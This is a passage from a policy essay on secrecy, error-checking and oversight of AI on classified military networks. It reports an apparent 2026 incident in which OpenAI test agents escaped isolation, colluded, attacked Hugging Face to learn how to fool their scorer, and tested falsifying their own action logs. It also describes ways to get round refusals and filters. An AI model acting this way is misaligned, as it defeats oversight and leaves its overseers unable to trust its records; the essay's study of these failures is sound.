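| Illustrative case | Chance that every analysis is flawed | Overall risk, per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| One analysis, 1% chance of a flaw | 1% | 11 |
| One analysis, 5% chance of a flaw | 5% | 51 |
| Two independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a flaw | 0.25% | 3.5 |
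| Two analyses, where the second fails half the time when the first is flawed | 2.5% | 26 |

Secrecy tends to push a programme from the third case towards the fourth. The programme can still order a second analysis, but the second team will often have the same data, employer and deadline as the first, and may have learned the subject from the same people.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often analyses are flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake. The result of an analysis also holds only if the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the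 arithmetic are all adequate.

Their best example comes from open science. A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

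The report had a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be alive to observe it. Because the argument was public, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom could find and correct the flaw, though the collider had already been running for five years. The corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

Uncertainty about an analysis can mean that the real risk is lower than stated as well as higher, but a stated risk close to zero has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Some critics worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems equally likely to cause the disaster. They also apply the formula to their own method. If a report states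 a risk of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million, someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the method is wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

More seriously, the risk if the analysis is flawed is largely a guess. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, flaws would add nothing to the total in the examples above. The formula therefore mainly helps to show that a tiny stated risk is of little use without some estimate of how reliable the analysis is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

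### Castle Bravo

A serious error in a secret nuclear calculation occurred in 1954. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Ord gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

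The main fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers at Los Alamos expected only lithium-6 to contribute energy, but lithium-7 contributed more. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction that mattered.

Ord thinks the ignition calculation should have had less than a 1 percent chance of a major error, and he takes Castle Bravo as a reason to doubt that it did. Castle Bravo's designers knew more about fusion in 1954 than Bethe and Teller had in 1942, and had worked on the problem for longer. But predicting a yield to within a factor of three differs from showing that a reaction will die out, and an argument with a large safety margin can survive a mistake that ruins a precise prediction. We also cannot infer from one error how often such errors happen, though it does show that talented, well-funded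 people can make them when the stakes are high.

### The Sandia engineers' campaign

People inside a secret programme sometimes find a flaw and get it fixed. Engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, found that an accident could set off a bomb and got the problem fixed. Eric Schlosser tells their story in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear weapons accidents.

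In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, concluded in a secret memo in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The Defense Department's 1968 safety standard required new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

Robert Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, doubted that the weapons already in service met this standard. Sandia's safety group had been subjecting bomb components to fire and other abuse. It found that a circuit board could char until it conducted electricity, so in a fire the current might bypass the switches that were supposed to block it. Any safety estimate that relied on those switches was therefore unreliable for accidents involving fire.

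The engineers' remedy was to put the parts that fire the bomb behind a strong barrier, which would open only for a coded signal that an accident was very unlikely to reproduce. Inside the barrier, they placed a component that would fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the barrier gave way.

On 15 November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, warned the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter that many of the bombs carried by aircraft might not be safe in an accident. He urged the government to modify or retire them.

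New weapons changed fairly quickly, and the first bomb with the complete safety system entered service in 1977. Sandia's engineers had real authority over new weapons because Sandia designed them. The armed forces already had the older ones, and generally preferred to spend their money on new weapons. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying short-range nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force kept missiles of this type on alert bombers for almost ten more years.

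Peurifoy kept pressing officials. By spring 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories were raising the problem with Congress, and *The Washington Post* had reported on it. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers. The House Armed Services Committee had asked three physicists with clearances, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of the stockpile. Their December 1990 report supported the engineers' main concerns and found that only about half of the weapons had the modern safety system.

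That was sixteen years after Fowler's letter, and the engineers had several advantages that Szilard and Franck lacked. They kept their clearances, and Peurifoy rose to vice-president. They could measure old weapons against an official standard and show a doubtful general a charred circuit board. They also accepted the weapons and the plans for using them, so officials had less reason to treat them as political opponents. They still needed Congress, the press and a panel from outside Sandia. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, because it made it easier to take weapons off alert. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, so no one can say how many disasters the changes prevented, if any.

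### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

The formula has its largest effect when the stated risk is tiny, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If someone already puts the risk at 10 percent, a small chance that the analysis is flawed barely changes the estimate. But the formula does apply when a developer claims its own model is safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that risk estimates generally rely heavily on expert judgement. The developer's claim does too, and it may be wrong in ways the developer hasn't noticed.

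The AI Futures Project published Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that companies typically told the public about a new capability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. He thought they would probably tell the White House, whose support would protect them against whistleblowers.

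A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was aligned, meaning it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the argument over whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and predicts equally important arguments about AGI that rely less on calculation and more on speculation. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information.

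His argument depends on a distinction between alignment failures that a system tries to hide and those it does not. Developers can find and correct the unhidden failures as they go. But a single failure that the system tries to hide could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than the people checking it and has wide access to their computers. He expected at least a few such failures in a hurried project, and thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that the people in charge believed to be safe.

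Kokotajlo also worried that if the system were aligned, the small group that controlled it could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid being held responsible for reckless decisions. He had once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would discover a secret American project anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

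He proposes that companies publish their best internal test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument for why a system is safe. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Companies would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers query internal models under close monitoring, though he does not want the models themselves published for anyone to copy. AI Futures Project estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics.

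The gain may be smaller than those multiples suggest, because a thousand researchers running the same test will tend to miss the same flaw. The proposals would help most if they brought in people with different methods and no stake in the result, as happened with the collider.

### Theft, misuse and rivals

The main argument for secrecy is that someone could steal the model. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the most capable national spying organisations have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, saboteurs and agent recruiters. Protecting a model from them would require isolated computers in guarded buildings and intensive background checks, which can take months or even years. By some counts, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might not pass. Strict secrecy could therefore also leave fewer people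 inside the project to catch mistakes.

Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on AI security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most staff do not need to read a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. A company could therefore guard the weights closely and still publish its safety case. Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 outside users is harder to reconcile with this, because Nevo also said there was no reliable way to stop people from extracting sensitive information by querying an online model.

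Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One asked about misuse, noting that AI companies did not give even academics access to models without built-in refusals. Another replied that giving access to 10,000 monitored researchers would be a small risk compared with a public release, except perhaps in biology. The first commenter agreed that monitoring could work well, especially if each researcher had a limited allowance and people audited a small sample of the conversations. Monitoring would not stop someone from publishing a dangerous result, so some findings would still have to stay secret.

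The commenters disagreed more about how disclosure would affect rivals, and nobody had evidence that could settle the question. One concern was that published test results and employees' remarks could show other American companies which research directions work and help those companies attract investment. The reply was that industry insiders and investors mostly know what is happening already, and that the important question is whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. The sceptic thought more transparency would probably increase safety spending, but gave a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would do net harm.

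Another commenter doubted that openness would spread power. He expected the government to take control if developers told the public about AGI and tried to set up a democratic process. This is a fair objection to Kokotajlo's hopes about power, but it doesn't affect his argument that more people would catch more errors.

### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine a failure inside an AI company. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when, without its knowledge, the AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer,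 asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. The three published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

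The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the test's answers, as was commonly believed. The agents could already produce answers. Some had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and not the staff, but people who judge a model's safety rely on such records. This partly supports Kokotajlo's concern about failures that a system hides, though investigators did find the evidence in this case.

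Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had good access in some respects. They spoke at some length with nine researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts for it. After the investigators raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the total rose to about 1,300 transcripts. They substantially revised their report as a result, so a report based only on the first visit would have been less reliable.

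OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, although the investigators could indicate whether it had removed something important. It removed some details of how the main model had been trained. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the behaviour had developed in training, which are among the things a regulator would most want to know. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

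METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could demand documents and testimony, as crash investigators can.

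Voluntary access has continued, and it can reveal problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### Whether it could have happened under classification

The investigation would have been much harder if the tests had been classified. OpenAI first heard of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and could say so publicly. A classified test on an isolated network might never have reached Hugging Face, which is an advantage of isolation. But if agents on that network had started exchanging forbidden messages, there would have been no outside victim to report them, and OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the messages in July.

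The investigators would also have needed clearances. They agreed on the questions with OpenAI on 29 July and published four weeks later, but a background check alone can take much longer than that. A government could have used experts who already had clearances, but few of them are likely to have METR's experience with AI agents.

Publication would have been the largest obstacle. OpenAI would have needed permission from officials, who could plausibly have argued that an account of a large hacking operation would help an enemy. Reviewers with security clearances might still have told the government what went wrong. The Drell panel published an unclassified version of its report, but it had the backing of a congressional committee, while Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had only an invitation from OpenAI.

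## What AI developers can see and control on classified networks

OpenAI could trace the July 2026 attack to its own agents because it had run them and held their records. When a military customer runs a model on a classified network, the customer holds the records and the developer may have none. Several AI laboratories have accepted such arrangements since 2024. Two of them, OpenAI and Google, had earlier promised to stay out of some or all military work.

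### Policy changes from 2014 to 2025

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders reportedly made it a condition of the sale that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and Hassabis described the condition to the journalist Steven Levy a year later. Google never published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened if Google broke its promise. The founders had kept this one right and sold Google control over everything the agreement didn't specify. According to a 2021 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, they spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made it hard to say which technology the promise covered.

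Google's cloud division took a contract for Project Maven, which Fortune (2026) describes as a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. After word spread among the staff early in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, reportedly told a staff meeting that it was better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like Google and not only with nationalistic defence contractors.

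The staff won anyway. In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, said Google would not renew the contract. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google could still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and similar tasks. In July the three DeepMind founders and Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

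OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company dropped those words in a general rewrite. It still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Anna Makanju, its vice-president for global affairs, said at Davos that the old ban had seemed to rule out work the company supported, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defence against drones, and its co-founder Sam Altman presented the partnership as support for democratic values.

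Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees had asked the company to end its military contracts. Hassabis's public statements don't make clear whether he changed his mind about military work between 2014 and 2025 or had little choice once Google owned the laboratory.

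Anthropic's founders did not have to reverse a general ban of this kind. Its chief executive and co-founder Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He also said that Anthropic had been the first company to put a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

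By mid-2025 the Pentagon had contracts with all four companies, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and called for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

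These companies needed the state's money much less than von Braun did in 1932. Their leaders also changed the rules themselves, in public, before most of the classified work began. Secrecy can't explain those changes, although it affected what the companies could do afterwards.

### How a model reaches a classified network

The best public description of a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that the government did not dispute, many of them based on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it had, because the government was accusing it of having too much. But the government ran the systems and offered no evidence against the account.

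The process has roughly these steps:

1. The developer trains a model for government users. Anthropic calls its version Claude Gov, and the Pentagon has used it since March 2025.
2. The government vets the company. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that lets it support Top Secret projects.
3. The developer hands the model to the Pentagon or to a defence contractor. Anthropic's role in deployment ends there.
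4. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
5. Approved users run the model. Their prompts often contain classified information, so the prompts, the answers and any logs become classified too.
6. To update the model, the developer trains a complete replacement, which goes through step 4 again.

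On a commercial service, the developer can usually read suspicious conversations, ban an account or change the model quickly. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. S&P Global reported that the government conceded at a court hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the government's consent.

Anthropic learns little even about Claude's ordinary mistakes. The court noted that the company had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance, but this is weak evidence that Claude made few errors, because Anthropic heard only what the customers chose to pass on. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the developer knows a great deal about Claude's general behavior but almost nothing about its behavior on secret tasks.

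Claude's place in the system also limits what it can do. An expert quoted by Scientific American said that Claude runs on top of other software in a few tightly controlled parts of the classified environment. It turns large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence and is not connected to "effectors", systems that carry out actions such as firing a weapon. A bad summary could still lead a person to order a strike on the wrong target, and the developer would probably never find out.

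The government has good reasons to keep the developer out. Prompts could reveal military plans, which would give a foreign spy service a strong motive to break into the laboratory that received them. If a company could switch off a model during an operation, so could a hacker or disloyal employee with access to the same control. Elected officials can also reasonably object to a supplier watching how the armed forces plan a war.

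OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that would leave the developer with more control. OpenAI agreed to deploy its models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs and updates. It said this would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting its limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would also help the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

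The post does not explain what these researchers can read, or whether they can report a violation to executives who lack clearances. A cloud can run on computers inside a classified network, so readers can infer little from the word "cloud" about who has access. Nobody outside the arrangement has confirmed that OpenAI's checks work.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. The training changes the weights, so the refusals stay with the model wherever the customer installs it, and they work even if the developer cannot see how the model is used. They depend less on the customer's cooperation after delivery than any other safeguard does.

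An analyst can still easily get around a model's refusals by describing a task in innocent terms or splitting it into harmless pieces. The need-to-know rule may split the task anyway, so that the analyst doesn't know its purpose and the prompt doesn't reveal it. For example, a request to match names with addresses doesn't show whether the government will use the list to deliver aid or to make arrests.

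A customer who can retrain the model may be able to remove its refusals directly. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Developers have strengthened their models since then, but the result is still a reason to ask who has permission to retrain a model on a classified network. The developer also can't count refusals there, so it doesn't know how often the model has refused forbidden requests, or whether it has received any.

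Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The customer therefore influences refusals before delivery by asking for a model that refuses less.

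How far the Pentagon has pushed OpenAI to limit its models' refusals is in dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a contract document, obtained by Biddle, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The request for documents had excluded drafts, and none of the released pages is labelled a draft. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the public can't check it without the signed contract.

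Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that read prompts and answers and can flag or block them. They are easier to change after delivery than refusals are, so it matters more who runs them. On commercial Claude, Anthropic's filters detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, so only the customer will know if the monitor flags a forbidden use.

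OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters. Google seems to have less control over its own. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google's contract requires it to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A company with such a contract might know that it had loosened a filter without learning what the customer did next.

Even a developer that controls the filter needs people to check the alerts. Suppose users send a million prompts, of which ten break the rules. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Two cleared engineers who each read 100 alerts a day would need about 50 working days to check them all. These figures are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever violations are rare, and on a classified network the developer can't simply hire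 more reviewers. It can raise the filter's threshold to get fewer alarms, but it will miss more violations.

The government is meanwhile asking suppliers for more information about their filters. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce White House rules on political neutrality in AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under those rules, some vendors may have to disclose the filters, hidden instructions and extra training they apply to a model. The rules don't cover national security systems, though they encourage agencies to follow them there where practicable. Disclosure goes only from the developer to the government, so the rules don't help developers see how the government uses their models.

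### Usage restrictions, cleared engineers and withdrawal

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses. The developer negotiates it but relies on the customer to comply. The court described Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon as a "purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

The customer's lawyers are also the first to interpret terms such as "all lawful uses", and they may do so in secret. From 2006 a secret US court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a law passed after the September 11 attacks. The public learned of this in 2013 from leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection. For years, officials would therefore have considered the programme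 to meet an "all lawful uses" standard.

Suing over a breach could also be difficult. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft the Navy had cancelled. The contractors said the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The Court found that judges could not decide this claim without exposing state secrets, so it left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. An AI company that accused the Pentagon of a secret misuse might get the same result.

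A cleared engineer on site can notice things that the company's headquarters can't. The employer chooses whom to send, but the state can end the engineer's access, as it ended Oppenheimer's. The engineer may work on one project and know nothing about the others. An engineer who sees a violation can't lawfully describe it to a manager who lacks the clearance or the need to know. Engineers who spend years with a military team may also come to share its aims, which makes them less likely to object.

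That closeness has benefits for safety, though giving developers more influence would not automatically make the work safer. The 2025 contracts asked the companies for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict how later models might go wrong, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The Pentagon evidently thinks the laboratories know things about future models that it doesn't, which gives them some authority. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the claim of special expertise dubious. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, worries that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake.

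A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. Anthropic can't do this remotely, and OpenAI says only that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Termination does little about a breach the company never learns of. It could also harm people who depend on the model for legitimate work, so a responsible developer would hesitate even when it was able to act.

A developer can still refuse to supply its next model, leaving the customer with one that quickly falls behind competitors' new releases. But this threat works only if the customer has no other suppliers, and the Pentagon has made sure that it has several. In May 2026 it made agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, according to DefenseScoop (2026), though Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief,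 told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. In August the Pentagon also added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which had previously offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### Contract terms in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The democratic case for such a clause is that Congress and the courts should set limits on the armed forces, and that commanders should not have to check a different company's rules for each piece of software. The main objection is that the law may not cover what the technology can now do. Anthropic argues that legislators never imagined surveillance on the scale that AI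 makes possible.

The table compares the known terms for the four laboratories. Anthropic's terms are those it had with the Pentagon before their relationship broke down over the company's last two restrictions.

| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Who controls refusals and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | OpenAI, by its own account |
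| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Not intended" for use without appropriate human oversight | Similar wording, for domestic mass surveillance | Google must reportedly make changes on request |
| xAI | "Any lawful purpose", reportedly | No contract wording found | No contract wording found | Not known |
| Anthropic | Specified government uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trained the refusals, and the customer holds the monitor's scores |

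OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids a use only where Pentagon policy requires human control. The policy it cites, a 2023 directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The excerpts it has published give a date only for the directive, so they do not confirm this, but the full contract might settle it.

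OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run in the cloud and not on the weapon. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a connected weapon, which could in principle receive a target from a model in a data centre.

OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms two days after publishing them. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, so a promise to obey the law might not prevent it. The new wording bars deliberate tracking of US persons, even with data the government bought commercially. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Because the terms use words like "intentionally"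 and "deliberate", they could still allow the government to gather information about Americans while looking for something else.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a public statement of 8 July in which OpenAI says its defence contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. The contract excerpts include qualifications that this summary omits, and the contract would count for more in a dispute.

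Google agreed to classified use in late April 2026, a day after more than 580 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. The Next Web quotes contract wording that names two purposes, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, which the system is "not intended" to serve and for which it "should not be used". The wording then adds a condition, "without appropriate human oversight". A lawyer would normally write "shall not" to create a firm duty. The wording also leaves unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, mass surveillance with a human supervisor might be acceptable. Built In reports that the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses the model.

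In February, after an internal ethics review, Google's leadership withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can make that choice without access to classified records because it knows a project's purpose before work begins. It knows much less about how its technology will be used when it supplies a general-purpose model that other people will connect to their own systems.

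Reports describe xAI's permission as broad, like Google's and OpenAI's, but no detailed restrictions have become public. Biddle had obtained one contract on classified use, OpenAI's, and was waiting for the government to release the others. Unless xAI's contract contains unpublished limits, a permission for any lawful use means that Musk's 2018 pledge would depend on what the Pentagon chooses to do, though it isn't evidence that Grok has directed a weapon.

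Anthropic's limits were the most firmly worded, but the company had no way to check whether they were followed. They now have little practical effect on new Pentagon work because on 25 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

### How Microsoft learned what an Israeli unit was doing

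Microsoft had more technical control over a military customer than Anthropic does, but still learned of a serious misuse from journalists. In May 2025, after staff protests, the company said reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August *The Guardian*, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings filled thousands of terabytes, stored mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered a new review by outside lawyers. *The Guardian* also reported that executives suspected some employees in Israel had not told them everything they knew about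 the unit's work. AI developers face the same risk with engineers who hold security clearances.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft's reviewers had not looked at the customer's data, because of the company's privacy commitments, and had relied instead on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report, such as the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

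Microsoft could act within weeks because it ran the servers and people who knew about the programme were willing to talk. On an American classified network, a source who revealed the same facts could go to prison, and a developer such as Anthropic would not run the servers, so it could not turn them off. If the government paid according to use, the developer might still notice an unusual bill, but the total would not show whether heavy use came from translation or surveillance.

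Microsoft's terms also covered more people. Smith said the company did not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The known surveillance limits of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect Americans or cover domestic surveillance, so even if one of these developers discovered a similar American programme aimed at foreigners abroad, the programme would probably not break its limits.

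Disabling the services did not end the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that the newspaper's sources expected the unit to use Amazon's cloud instead.

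## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer after journalists exposed misuse. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its best chance of limiting that use was in the contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the Pentagon recorded the company as a supply-chain risk until March 2026, according to the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

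### Three months of negotiation

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

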